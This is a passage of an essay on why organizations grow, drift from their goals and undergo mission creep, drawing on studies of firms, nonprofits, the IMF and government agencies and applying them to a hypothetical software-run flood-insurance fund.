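Firm deaths alone did little to change the mix of sizes. About 90% of the original firms had started with fewer than five employees, as had 85% of those that survived to age 15. Growth among the survivors reduced the share with fewer than five employees to about 60%. The 1,248 firms that grew from fewer than five employees to 20 or more were under 5% of the survivors but accounted for about 40% of the net increase in survivors' jobs. Selection could build on this growth only if whatever made these firms grow continued to do so.

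### Growth that doesn't repeat

In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Later researchers described firm growth as close to a random walk, in which each period's change is unrelated to the one before. Coad and colleagues (2013) compared a new firm to a gambler who needs money to stay in the game. The firm gains resources in good years, loses them in bad years, and fails when it runs out. In this view, its survival depends on the resources it has accumulated, even if its growth is mostly luck.

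Coad and colleagues tracked about 6,000 UK businesses that began trading in 2004 and recorded whether each firm's sales growth was above or below the median each year. Over five years there are 32 possible sequences of above- and below-median growth, and none was much more common than the others. Anyadike-Danes and Hart note that the data did not fit all the gambling model's predictions, though Coad and colleagues considered it a reasonable starting point, especially for the newest and smallest firms.

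Derbyshire and Garnsey (2015) objected to the comparison with gambling and studied growth in another group of new firms. *On the consequences of firm growth* (Freel and Gordon, 2020) reports that of the almost 40,000 UK firms in this group, which all started in 2005, 12,297 (31%) grew in at least one of four years and only three grew in all four.

Chance alone would produce almost the same result. If every firm had the same independent chance of growing each year, and 31% grew at least once in four years, that chance would be about 9%, since 1 − 0.91⁴ is about 0.31. We would then expect 40,000 × 0.09⁴, or about 2.6, firms to grow in all four years. This rough check ignores early deaths and differences between firms. But if even a few hundred firms had followed a rule that reliably made them grow every year, far more than three would have grown in all four.

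Rapid growth is also hard to repeat. According to a count cited by Freel and Gordon, only 69 companies had appeared more than once in 22 years on *Inc.* magazine's list of fast-growing American companies. They also cite research in which one period's fastest growers were as likely to come from the previous period's worst performers as from its best.

Firms' growth may look random only because outsiders cannot predict it. Derbyshire and Garnsey argue that entrepreneurs use skill to match their firms' resources to opportunities, but that tiny differences have such large effects that growth is unpredictable. Anyadike-Danes and Hart point out that it is often impossible to tell from the data whether growth comes from such a process or from real chance. Under either explanation, this year's growth is a poor guide to next year's, so the distinction matters little for selection.

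Among survivors from the 1998 group, the firms that started smallest grew fastest. Those that started with fewer than five employees reached nearly five times their original size on average, compared with 1.4 times for those that started with 20 or more. This contradicts Gibrat's proposal and is the opposite of what we would expect if large size led to faster growth. But most of the firms in these UK studies were young and tiny, so the results are a poor guide to a dominant carmaker or a long-established agency.

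### If the structure is software

All this evidence comes from organizations run by people, so applying it to institutions built from software requires inference. The two may differ most in inheritance. Freel and Gordon interviewed the owners of six firms that had grown quickly and then had mixed results. One, a safety company, nearly doubled its sales in 2010 and doubled them again in 2011, largely by winning new clients, including two major ones within three weeks. Its performance then fell sharply. Another firm could have copied the company's procedures exactly without getting those clients.

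But a rule in software is easy to keep and copy, so if a fund grows because of its pricing model, selection has a lasting trait to build on, which it seems to have lacked among the new UK firms. A fund with copied software would also avoid some of the usual difficulties of a new organization, whose staff have to learn their roles and how to work together, though it would still have to win customers from established rivals.

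Some limits on growth also depend on people. Freel and Gordon describe an older theory in which growth slows because founders end up with management work they never wanted. Software would not have this problem, but automated firms would still face ordinary costs. A dairy company in the same study opened a second site, which doubled its overheads without doubling its sales. All six firms in the study had signalled an ambition to keep growing, but that was not enough to sustain their growth.

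The effect on inertia is harder to predict. If engineers can edit a rule in an afternoon, test it on a copy of the institution and restore the old version if it fails, changing the core becomes less dangerous and selection for inertia should weaken. That would make it easier for a ministry to restrain a fund, but also for the fund to start insuring cottages, which an inert organization would be slow to do.

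But an easy edit can still cause serious problems. An institution made of many connected machine-learning models could be intricate and opaque, so a small change to the forecasting model might disturb the prices and funding bids that depend on it. The theorems of Hannan and colleagues imply that selection for inertia would then be stronger. Quick changes may not bring much benefit either. *Evolutionary Logics* reports research in which organizations that entered a promising area of knowledge only after its value became clear gained less in the market than those that had been committed to it for longer.

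Researchers could test the idea about inheritance by repeating the four-year count with automated firms. Suppose 9% of 40,000 such firms grew in the first year, and each firm that grew had an even chance of growing again the next. About 450 would then grow in all four years, compared with two or three if growth were random each year. If most of those 450 ran the same code, and similar firms with different code did not keep growing this way, that would be good evidence that a rule for growth was persisting.

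## Why do organizations come to serve their own upkeep?

Selection changes which organizations exist, but an organization can also stop pursuing its purpose without any rival dying or growing. In what sociologists call goal displacement, a means, such as a rule, a metric or the organization's own survival, replaces the end it once served. The classic studies of a political party, government offices and a dam-building agency give different causes for this. The differences matter for an institution built from tools because software may lack one cause and still have another.

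### Leaders who depend on the party

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, belonged to Germany's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. In 1911 he published an explanation of why a small group of permanent leaders ran a party committed to democracy.

Michels argues in *Oligarchy* that ten thousand party members cannot meet to settle every question, so they elect delegates. At first the members control these delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, for example, a representative needed written authority signed by every member before he could negotiate over wages. But as the work becomes more complicated, the party begins to train and pay specialists. Ordinary members can no longer supervise them, and people elected for one task end up keeping their posts for life.

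Of the 141 students who attended the party's Berlin training school in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. An official who would otherwise return to a factory has a strong reason to keep the party safe, whatever it achieves. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes the theory but accepts that the party offered such people social mobility and relative affluence.

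Yet Michels did not consider career interest the main cause. He argued that a large party cannot do without expert leadership, whether or not its leaders wish to consolidate their position, so part of his mechanism does not depend on ambition.

Michels's "iron law" predicts rule by a few, which is different from growth, although leaders may expand an organization to protect themselves. When German socialist leaders found that they could not suppress an independent Young Socialist movement, they took charge of it, leaving the Young Socialists with four of the twelve seats on its governing committee. Scholars still disagree about when the law holds. In 1956 Lipset, Trow and Coleman described a well-known exception, a printers' union, the International Typographical Union.

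### Rules that become ends

The American sociologist Robert Merton looked at ordinary officials instead of leaders. He first published his account in 1940, and Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, sums it up in four steps:

1. A bureaucracy works well only if its officials respond reliably and follow the rules strictly.
2. Their devotion turns the rules into absolutes, and they stop relating them to any purpose.
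3. They then adapt badly to cases that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.
4. The same devotion that makes the office efficient in general makes it inefficient in these cases.

One such case was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. US citizenship required five years of continuous residence, and officials ruled that the expedition had interrupted Balchen's. He had travelled on an American ship to a region called Little America, but they would not assume that the region was American soil.

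Merton's argument depends mostly on the second step. He suggests that organizations instil more devotion than they need, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. Pensions, rising salaries and promotion by seniority then reward officials for conforming. Merton thought self-interest alone was too simple an explanation, because officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose on them.

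Hannan and Freeman traced structural inertia to the same demand for reliability. Inertia, too, makes an organization persist, and it could even prevent growth. If the flood-insurance fund employed a clerk whose rules covered only farms, for example, he would turn away the owner of a holiday cottage.

### Paying for support

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Philip Selznick's study of it, *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), did much to establish his influence on organization theory, according to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021).

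In Selznick's account, the new Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) needed local allies to survive. It chose to work through existing institutions and handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to better-off farmers. These allies defended the TVA politically. In return, they gained a say in what it did, and it gave up some of its plans for public land around its reservoirs. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's decision-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The TVA came to serve its own upkeep because it depended on outside support and compromised its original goals to keep it.

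The TVA also grew into the largest electric utility in the United States. From its founding to June 1957, its power programme earned a net $413.4 million, while its other operations cost a net $175.8 million. In 1959 it spent $186.7 million operating the power programme and $28.7 million on everything else. These figures could mean that the activity that brought in money crowded out the rest. They fit equally well with *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis, which explains the agency's early development by political conflict and "ruthless domination".

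### The March of Dimes

An organization's survival is hardest to justify once it has finished its job. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes an American charity that faced this problem. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio, and chose his former law partner Basil O'Connor to run it. O'Connor built a network of 3,100 county chapters and raised small gifts from tens of millions of people. The money paid for research, training, public education and patient care.

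Jonas Salk began developing a polio vaccine with the foundation's money in 1951. O'Connor saw at once that success would leave the foundation without its purpose, and compared himself to the head of General Motors waiting for his car to become obsolete. He recruited Melvin Glasser to think about the foundation's future. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public for the foundation, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders. The results suggested that the foundation could probably take on other health problems if it kept its local chapters and its middle-class volunteers. O'Connor said that closing such an organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

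Glasser wrote 28 criteria for judging possible missions. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, which suited a strategy of collecting small gifts from many donors. He had identified the health of old people as a huge public concern, but O'Connor thought it would not interest the chapters. The leaders also expected the taboo around mental illness to make it hard to raise money for research. They were looking for a disease to suit the fundraising and research operation they had built to fight an earlier one. This is a clear example of goal displacement, although they also had the better reason that the foundation's expertise in viruses might be useful elsewhere.

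The Salk vaccine proved safe and effective in April 1955. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the organization, now called the National Foundation, would be a "flexible force" against viral diseases, arthritis, birth defects and disorders of the nervous system. The public was unmoved, because people regarded arthritis as a normal part of old age and knew little about birth defects, since families usually kept affected children out of sight. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor ended the aid to patients in 1960, headquarters merged chapters to save money, and many volunteers left.

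After handing its arthritis work to a strengthened Arthritis Foundation in 1964, and with polio under control, the foundation could concentrate on birth defects. Its 1965 campaign brought the first rise in donations in a decade.

Baghdady and Maddock conclude that a new mission must be as focused and compelling as the old one. The timing only partly supports this. Donations started to fall immediately after the vaccine's success in 1955, three years before the foundation announced its broad mission, so the defeat of polio must explain at least the beginning of the decline. When the leaders narrowed the mission, they also expanded public education and began training volunteers, and either change might have helped the 1965 campaign.

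The foundation's structure of chapters, volunteers and a research programme gave its leaders a reason to continue and limited which missions they could choose. But donors were leaving, and without intervention the foundation would probably have shrunk or closed. It survived because a few identifiable people spent years planning how to keep it going and then corrected their first plan. Nobody knows whether a different president would have closed it.

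The organization also survived without growing much. Its annual revenue rose from $35 million in 1958 to more than $244 million half a century later, but US consumer prices rose about sevenfold in that time, so its real income was roughly the same. It voluntarily gave up its work on arthritis, which an organization with a strong drive to expand would be unlikely to do.

### Do missions follow money?

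Baghdady and Maddock say that no major voluntary health organization had planned such a change before. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often organizations put the need for funds ahead of their missions, and larger studies provide better evidence.

In *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word*, Berlan (2013) tested a model from organization theory. In this model, outside forces, especially funders, press an organization to change its mission, and features such as its board affect how well it resists. He followed 152 internationally active US nonprofits from 1997 to 2010 through almost 2,000 tax filings, each with a brief description of the organization's purpose. The wording changed substantially 266 times, and 131 of these changes altered the range of activities the description allowed.

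Funding explained very little of this. Neither the share of income from government nor any feature of the board was significantly related to changes in mission. Nonprofits that relied heavily on one type of funding were, if anything, less likely to change their wording, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The clearest predictor was the year 2008, when the tax authority redesigned the form and the odds of a change in wording were about 4.5 times those in 1998.

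However, nonprofits with more government funding were more likely to change their programmes without changing their mission. Goal displacement could well take this form. Government money also made up only 9% of the average nonprofit's income, so the study could not test the effects of heavy dependence on it.

Berlan found more support in his case studies for a different explanation, in which groups of staff compete over how to interpret the mission. The charity Water For People had carried out scattered projects in at least 44 countries when a new director of international programmes and his allies persuaded its leadership to concentrate on five. Its annual revenue later rose from $3–5 million to more than $13 million. As with the March of Dimes, income rose after people decided to narrow the organization's work.

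Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, studied 155 charities in Minneapolis–St Paul that survived from 1980 into the 1990s. They tested whether a charity's funding predicted which activities and beneficiaries its mission statement would name four years later. Overall, neither reliance on donations nor reliance on government money did.

The activities that a charity's partners listed in their own statements did matter. The estimates, which pool nine kinds of activity, imply that when half of a charity's partners, weighted by the strength of their ties, listed an activity, the charity had about 3.6 times the odds of listing it four years later, compared with a charity that had the same mission but no partners listing it. Financial uncertainty did not strengthen this effect, so the charities were probably not copying one another out of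 worry about money.

Koch and colleagues found that the mission statements were a good guide to the services managers said they provided, which weakens the objection that such statements are only words. A more serious limitation is that the study left out charities that had closed. It could also have missed changes that lasted only a year or two. The paper also cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents admitted changing priorities or goals to win a particular donation.

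Managers can also refuse such a donation. *Change Can Be Good*, a draft paper by Tremblay-Boire, describes a pilot study of 52 Canadian charities. Fifteen said a funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one, but only three complied, and one of those later returned to its old structure. Charities may not like to admit giving in, so the true number could be higher. Still, dependence on funders seems to put pressure on an organization without fully determining what it does.

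### Software in the roles

In the flood-insurance fund, programs do the work of Merton's officials. They have no pensions and take no pride in their procedures, so his second step cannot happen. The third step still can, because a program may apply its rule to an unforeseen case as literally as the officials applied theirs to Balchen. But an engineer can edit the rule without the program resenting the change.

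The career motive Michels described disappears too. But expert leadership could remain indispensable if the ministry's officials forgot how to price flood risk and could no longer judge the pricing model. This would make the fund hard to close, but it would not make the fund grow. Selznick's mechanism requires somebody to notice a threat and strike a bargain, but the fund still depends on outside money.

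Goal displacement can be defined without reference to motives. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, uses a deletion test. A rater removes every sentence of a reply that only reassures, validates or encourages the user. If the rest does not substantially advance the user's goal, the reply has displaced that goal. One could test an institution in a similar way, by setting aside whatever it does only because doing so brings in money and checking whether the rest still accomplishes its task. Software could fail this test in two ways that involve neither sentiment nor careers.

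### When a metric replaces the task

The first route is through a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The ministry wants to protect farms, but it counts policies. Suppose a software update splits each of the fund's farm policies into three, for buildings, livestock and machinery. The fund's policy count triples, though no additional farm is covered. If the fund previously sold 20% of all policies and the other funds don't copy it, its share of next year's budget rises to 43%.

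This can happen by accident, whereas a program trained to maximize the number of policies would be aiming at growth. A harder case is a metric that does not include size.

Suppose engineers add a program that tries out different lists of property to insure, and keeps whichever list gives the smallest percentage error in the forecast of yearly claims. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each policy has an independent 2% chance of a claim each year and that all claims are equally large. Even a perfect forecast of the average will miss by a typical fraction of

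√(0.98 / 0.02*n*) = 7 / √*n*

where *n* is the number of policies. This is 22% for 1,000 policies and 11% for 4,000, so the program will tend to keep the longer list. Real floods hit neighbours together, which means that adding more property on the same flood plain helps less than adding property elsewhere. A program that seeks only accuracy would therefore push the fund into new regions.

If the ministry removed the extra property once, the error would rise, and the program would add the property back in a later trial. The program prefers small errors, but nothing in the fund represents growth as a goal. The pressure to grow weakens as the fund gets larger, because going from 4,000 policies to 16,000 reduces the error by only another 5.5 percentage points.

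Optimizing other metrics would shrink the fund. A program that minimized claims per policy would drop the farms that flood most often. Optimizing a proxy can therefore pull an institution away from its task by making it either larger or smaller, and it produces growth only when a larger institution scores better on the proxy.

People sometimes object when a metric rewards the wrong work. Tremblay-Boire describes a funder whose measure rewarded nonprofits for developing affordable housing, though one nonprofit argued that minor home repairs would do more for its neighbourhood. A software program scored on new housing would not raise that objection, because it would have no view about what the neighbourhood needed.

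### Keeping what pays

An institution can also drift just by keeping the activities that attract funds. Koch and colleagues cite a 1966 study of programmes for the blind, which came to focus on "employable" adults because this group appealed more to donors.

Suppose the fund's accounting program gives each activity exactly as much money next year as it brought in this year. Each pound spent on insuring ordinary farms brings in £1.00, and each pound spent on insuring holiday cottages brings in £1.10. For the farms that flood most often, each pound brings in only £0.70, because their premiums are so high that few farmers buy insurance. The table shows how a budget of £100,000 would change over time, in thousands of pounds.

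| Year | Ordinary farms | Farms that flood most | Cottages | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.4 | 13.0 | 93.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 113.6 |

The fund abandons the farms in greatest need long before it grows. It shrinks for five years and starts growing only once the gains from cottages exceed the losses elsewhere. If the ministry halved every activity's budget in year 20, the fund would return to its previous size 16 years later, as long as cottage owners kept buying and the ministry could still pay. Replacing the forecasting or pricing model with one that performed equally well would make no difference.

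The studies of nonprofits suggest that this filter is fairly weak in human organizations, where managers can turn down money and keep unprofitable work going because they believe in it. The fund will do these things only if somebody writes them into its rules. Excluding cottages from the list of eligible property would stop the growth, and the fund would settle at a stable budget of about £80,000. But this would not bring back the farms that flood most, whose owners needed the insurance most.

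## Does mission creep need officials who want more?

Mission creep is the gradual widening of an organization's tasks beyond its original mandate. The flood-insurance fund underwent mission creep when its accounting rule moved money towards holiday cottages, but when it happens in real agencies, people usually blame the officials. One explanation is that officials want larger budgets and take on more work to get them. Another is that an agency's expertise, its procedures and requests from outside keep producing new tasks, whether or not its officials want it to grow.

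### Officials who want larger budgets

The economist William Niskanen gave the first explanation its standard form in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), where he concluded that most government bureaus are too large and grow too fast. He had already set out the core of the model in a 1968 article, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*.

Niskanen's model has two main assumptions. First, the head of a bureau tries to maximize its total budget, because salary, reputation, power and the ability to change things all tend to rise with it. Second, the sponsor, usually a legislature, pays a lump sum for a package of work instead of a price per unit, so it faces an all-or-nothing offer. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that the bureau can exploit this by exaggerating the cost of any smaller package, because the legislature doesn't know the bureau's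 costs. According to The Monkey Cage's *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013), Niskanen began with a passive sponsor and later allowed its members to pursue their own interests too.

In Niskanen's worked example, the marginal value of a service to the public is 200 − *Q*, where *Q* is the number of units, and the average cost is 75 + *Q*/4. A competitive industry would produce 100 units and sell them for 100 each, or 10,000 in total. A bureau can keep expanding until the total value of its work only just covers the total cost:

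200*Q* − *Q*²/2 = 75*Q* + *Q*²/4

The bureau therefore produces about 167 units on a budget of about 19,400. The last unit costs 158 and is worth 33. The bureau produces too much, but an auditor would find no waste because it produces each unit as cheaply as possible.

The lump-sum payment can cover the cost of any output up to 167 units, so the payment rule only sets a ceiling. The bureau reaches that ceiling because the official wants a larger budget. If a program with no preference for large budgets wrote the requests, the model would not predict how much the bureau would produce.

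The prediction also depends on what officials want. Miller and Moe (1983) discuss critics who thought that officials might want slack, meaning money beyond what the work requires, as well as or instead of a large budget. Niskanen similarly turned to the discretionary budget in *Bureaucrats and politicians* (1975). This is the gap between what a bureau receives and the least it could spend on the same output. In the worked example the gap is widest at 83 units, so an official who maximized it would produce less than the competitive industry. In a 1996 reassessment, Niskanen called the book's framework clearly incomplete.

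The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials had much reason to maximize budgets. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, contrasted Niskanen with Anthony Downs, who thought that officials' conservatism limited their pursuit of money. In Dunleavy's own bureau-shaping model, much of a department's budget may go straight to contractors or other public bodies, which does little for senior officials. They would rather run a small, elite office that does interesting work close to political power. When budgets are cut, they may hand routine operations to somebody else, so self-interest can make an agency smaller.

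Britain's Next Steps reforms, which began in 1988 and moved much routine work from central departments to separate agencies, seemed to fit this account. *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) tested the account by interviewing senior civil servants, and judged it a significant advance on budget maximization, but flawed.

*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects other appraisals and tests of Niskanen's theory. One chapter, by Robert Young, found only a weak link between budget growth and officials' careers. Another, Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites a 1977 estimate that rising public demand accounts for only about half of the growth in the public sector. Budget-seeking officials could explain some of the rest, but so could anything else the estimate left out.

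*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) offers more direct evidence about what officials want. It compared the views of senior US federal executives with those of the public and found that the executives were generally less keen on higher spending. A survey can't show what the same people ask for in budget negotiations, but the result counts somewhat against a theory that assumes officials want bigger budgets.

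### Expertise, rules and redefinition

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, call Niskanen's hypothesis "rather battered". They note that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed those bodies' then-recent expansion. In their account, international organizations have power because people accept their rules and expertise as impartial, and the same rules and expertise draw the organizations into new work.

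In one of their examples, the United Nations (UN) and the European Union train police in non-Western countries because they expect professional policing to support democracy. But professional police need courts that can try the people they arrest, courts need trained lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. A training course thus leads to a plan to remake a legal system, and each addition is a reasonable response to a problem left by the previous one.

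Organizations can also widen a mandate by redefining a word in it. During the struggle against apartheid, the UN Security Council classified human rights abuses in South Africa as threats to security, which gave the UN grounds to get involved. The link between human rights and security later became routine. In other cases an organization redefines the problem to suit its methods. Barnett and Finnemore cite James Ferguson's study of the World Bank in Lesotho, which found that the bank's description of the country bore little resemblance to what historians and geographers saw there, but did contain the kinds of problems the bank knew how to solve.

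This explanation doesn't need officials who want a larger budget, but it still assumes that they want something. Barnett and Finnemore treat international organizations as purposive actors and compare their officials to missionaries who want to spread certain values. Only some of the steps would work without such people. If somebody asked a language model what a good police force requires, it would probably mention courts, and if a rule turned every listed requirement into a new project, the chain could continue without anyone wanting to spread values. In the UN and the European Union, though, people decided to follow the chain from one requirement to the next.

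### The IMF's lengthening conditions

Governments founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1944 to support an orderly system of exchange rates and to lend to members that ran short of foreign currency. Its founding articles did not mention conditions on loans. *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004) uses loan documents to trace how such conditions spread. Peru's first agreement, in 1954, was two pages long and had no explicit performance criteria (conditions a government must meet to keep receiving the money). The 1963 agreement was six pages long and set fiscal and monetary targets. By 1993 the agreement was 13 pages long and also covered trade, privatization and labour law.

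Structural criteria, which require lasting changes to an economy's institutions, rose from an average of 2 per loan programme in 1987 to 16 in 1997, then fell to 12 by 1999. A much larger dataset, from *IMF Conditionality and Development Policy Space, 1985-2014* (Kentikelenis, King and Stubbs, 2016), now contains 55,465 individual conditions extracted from three decades of loan agreements.

Babb and Buira trace the IMF's mission creep to different causes in different periods. In the early years the United States, the IMF's most powerful member, blocked loans until the IMF adopted strict conditions, and lending fell to zero in 1950. Standard fiscal targets then gave the young IMF a role that the United States supported. In the 1970s the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed, many countries found they could borrow from private banks, and the IMF ran short of borrowers. By the end of that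 decade its agreements routinely required governments to keep up their payments to private creditors.

Babb and Buira mostly blame the US Treasury for the structural conditions, and call this "mission push". As evidence, they note that the IMF kept promoting free-market reforms after many academic economists had begun to question them, and that it took on money laundering and terrorism, which its staff probably knew little about. They admit that the evidence is circumstantial, since outsiders cannot examine the staff's internal discussions.

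Some prominent insiders objected to the IMF's wider role. Joseph Gold, who had long directed the legal department, denied that the IMF's purposes gave it jurisdiction over economic growth. Jacques Polak, who devised its original approach to lending, opposed making the free movement of capital part of its mission. The IMF's resources fell from 14% of world imports in 1970 to under 3% by 2004, while its tasks multiplied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials successfully maximized its budget. Babb and Buira suggest that scarcity may have led the IMF to set stricter conditions as a way to ration loans.

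The legal article *From Macro to Micro to “Mission-Creep”* disputes that the IMF exceeded its mandate, arguing that the IMF's founders foresaw a wider role and that its Articles of Agreement provide for one. Babb and Buira accept that the Articles mention growth and employment but dispute that this justifies requiring privatization. The disagreement is hard to settle because the mandate is so vague.

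The draft paper *Global Governance Unbound* (2024) used software to sort the text of 3,571 IMF staff papers from 2004 to 2018 by topic. The number of topics per year fluctuated until 2015 and then rose steadily. Climate change and gender equality were the clearest additions, although they accounted for only nine of the 502 topics in the whole collection. Before 2015 the word "climate" usually referred to the business climate, while later papers discussed adaptation and disasters. The volume of text stayed roughly constant, so the new subjects seem to have displaced some work on the IMF's core concerns.

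The draft attributes this to staff and leaders who gain from a wider remit. But counting topics cannot establish motives, and the rise also coincided with outside events such as the Paris climate agreement taking effect in 2016. Expertise can also spread between colleagues. Clark and co-authors studied IMF missions from 2010 to 2019 and found that staff who had worked alongside climate-minded colleagues later gave better advice on climate. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) describes several sources of new topics, including groups of member states, other organizations, events in the world economy and the IMF's own management.

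### A model without motives

With so many sources of new work, it may help to ignore motives and count what an institution starts and stops. Suppose it runs 50 programmes. Each year, every programme leads to an average of 0.10 accepted extensions, meaning new programmes that grow out of it, and has a 4% chance of closing. If *N*ₜ is the number of programmes in year *t*, then on average

*N*ₜ₊₁ = *N*ₜ(1 + *b* − *d*)

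where *b* is the extension rate and *d* is the closure rate. Here the institution grows by 6% a year and has about 160 programmes after 20 years. If the closure rate rises to 0.12, it shrinks by 2% a year and ends with about 33.

People's wants affect the result only by changing one of the two rates, *b* or *d*. Niskanen's budget maximizer would raise *b*, and Dunleavy's bureau-shaper might raise *d* by giving work away. Without officials who want more, mission creep requires something else to keep *b* above *d*.

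An institution's mission may grow even if no official wants it to, because events prompt the institution to start new activities but rarely to end old ones. In the insurance fund, a flood that damages something no policy covers could trigger a program to draft a new kind of policy. An approval rule could accept every draft whose forecast premiums exceed its forecast claims. Unless somebody has written a rule for reviewing old policies, the fund will keep them.

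The UN has a similar imbalance. The UN's *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946 that could contain mandates. The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025) reports that many remain technically active and that member states never return to most of them. More than 85% of mandates have no provision for review or termination, according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025). Staff cannot retire these mandates because that decision belongs entirely to member states, according to the review's official record. The blogger casquebleu, in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, denies that mandates cause the UN's duplication and inefficiency, so a long list of them does not prove that the UN does too much.

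Like the sector of reinvesting firms, the growing institution in the model passes part of the test for a drive. If a government closed half of the institution's programmes in one year and the rates stayed the same, the institution would return to its old size in about 12 years. However, the model provides no way to distinguish useful extensions from excessive ones. A real institution would also eventually run out of related things to do.

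### Cheap drafting and automatic expiry

The extension rate, *b*, is the number of proposals per programme per year multiplied by the share that the institution accepts. If each programme produces one proposal every two years and the institution accepts one in five, *b* is 0.10. Officials spend time drafting proposals, and AI could cut that time to almost nothing. If this doubled the number of proposals and the acceptance share stayed the same, *b* would rise to 0.20 and the institution would have about 970 programmes after 20 years.

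This result depends on who approves the proposals. If a committee only has time to accept five a year, extra drafts lengthen the queue. The institution then grows to about 92 programmes in 20 years and eventually levels off at 125, when closures also reach five a year. Automated drafting is therefore much more likely to cause mission creep if approvals are automated too.

| Extensions | Closure rate | Programmes after 20 years |
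|---|---|---|
| 0.10 per programme | 0.04 | 160 |
| 0.10 per programme | 0.12 | 33 |
| 0.20 per programme | 0.04 | 970 |
| 0.20 per programme | 0.12 | 233 |
| Five a year in total | 0.04 | 92 |

Niskanen suggested paying a bureau's top managers less when its budget for a given output rises. That might restrain an official who wants more money, but it would have no effect on a drafting program and an approval rule. An automatic review or expiry date would act directly on the closure rate. If a fifth of programmes come up for review each year and reviewers close 10% of them, *d* rises by only 0.02, and the original institution still reaches about 110 programmes. Reviewers would have to close 30% to stop it growing.

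The UN has begun to move in this direction. On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on mandates by 168 votes to four (Global Issues, *UN80*, 2026). It commits member states to writing review clauses into new mandates, but retirement clauses only "as appropriate" (text reproduced in Dodds, *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*, 2026). An attempt to review mandates about twenty years earlier had disappointing results. A mandate with a review clause can also still continue if nobody acts, whereas one with an expiry date ends.

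### Do agencies ever die?

Many people believe that government agencies almost never close, which would put *d* near zero. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing a large sample of US federal agencies in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the original 175, 148 had survived, a closure rate of about 0.3% a year. Because so few closed, new agencies more than doubled the total, to 394, which is growth of about 1.6% a year.

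Kaufman's method missed any agency that both began and ended between the two dates. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended by 1997. If agencies were created at a steady pace and all faced the same risk, this would imply a closure rate of just under 5% a year, about fifteen times Kaufman's. Lewis also found that political turnover made closure more likely, so closures often depend on someone wanting the agency gone.

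Agencies do die, but a rate of 5% would not stop an institution from growing if its extension rate were 10%. The figures are also for whole agencies. When one closes, another often takes over its work, so tasks may last longer than the agencies that perform them.

US states have tried to make legislatures decide whether agencies should continue by passing sunset laws, under which an agency expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976. About 35 other states followed within a few years, but roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990. The reviews took legislators a great deal of time, and most agencies survived them.

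Texas has had its sunset law since 1977. It has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged about 50 more into other bodies or transferred their work. With around 130 agencies subject to review, the outright closures come to less than 1% a year, far below the extra six percentage points that would halt growth in the model. The reviews may have improved many of the agencies that survived, and some of the closures might have happened anyway.

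Software could make reviews cheaper, which would remove one reason that states gave up on them, but it could also make renewal requests cheaper to prepare. If the insurance fund's drafting program produced a complete renewal request for every expiring policy type, and the approval rule accepted every complete request, every one of those types would continue and the expiry dates would add nothing to *d*. The ministry would have to add grounds for refusal to the approval rule, such as a limit on the number of policy types or a requirement that each one protect farms.

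## Can competition force automated firms to expand?

A public agency can stay the same size for decades if its sponsor keeps paying, but a firm has to keep up with its rivals. Karl Marx argued that competition compels every capitalist to keep extending his capital just to preserve it. Economists call this a growth imperative, a condition under which a firm, household or state must grow to avoid serious harm, whatever it prefers. If growth imperatives exist, they could apply to a firm run by software as much as to one run by people, because a firm can go bankrupt whether or not anyone in it is ambitious.

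### Debt, profit and technology

Economists have proposed many sources for a compulsion to expand, and Richters and Siemoneit (2017) reviewed them against a strict standard in *Fear of stagnation?*. They define a firm as facing a growth imperative if outside conditions require it to increase its economic efforts to avoid "existential consequences", such as no longer covering its costs. They call weaker pressures growth drivers. For a whole economy, they use an older definition, under which a growth imperative exists if the economy has to grow to avoid crises, regardless of what anyone in it wants.

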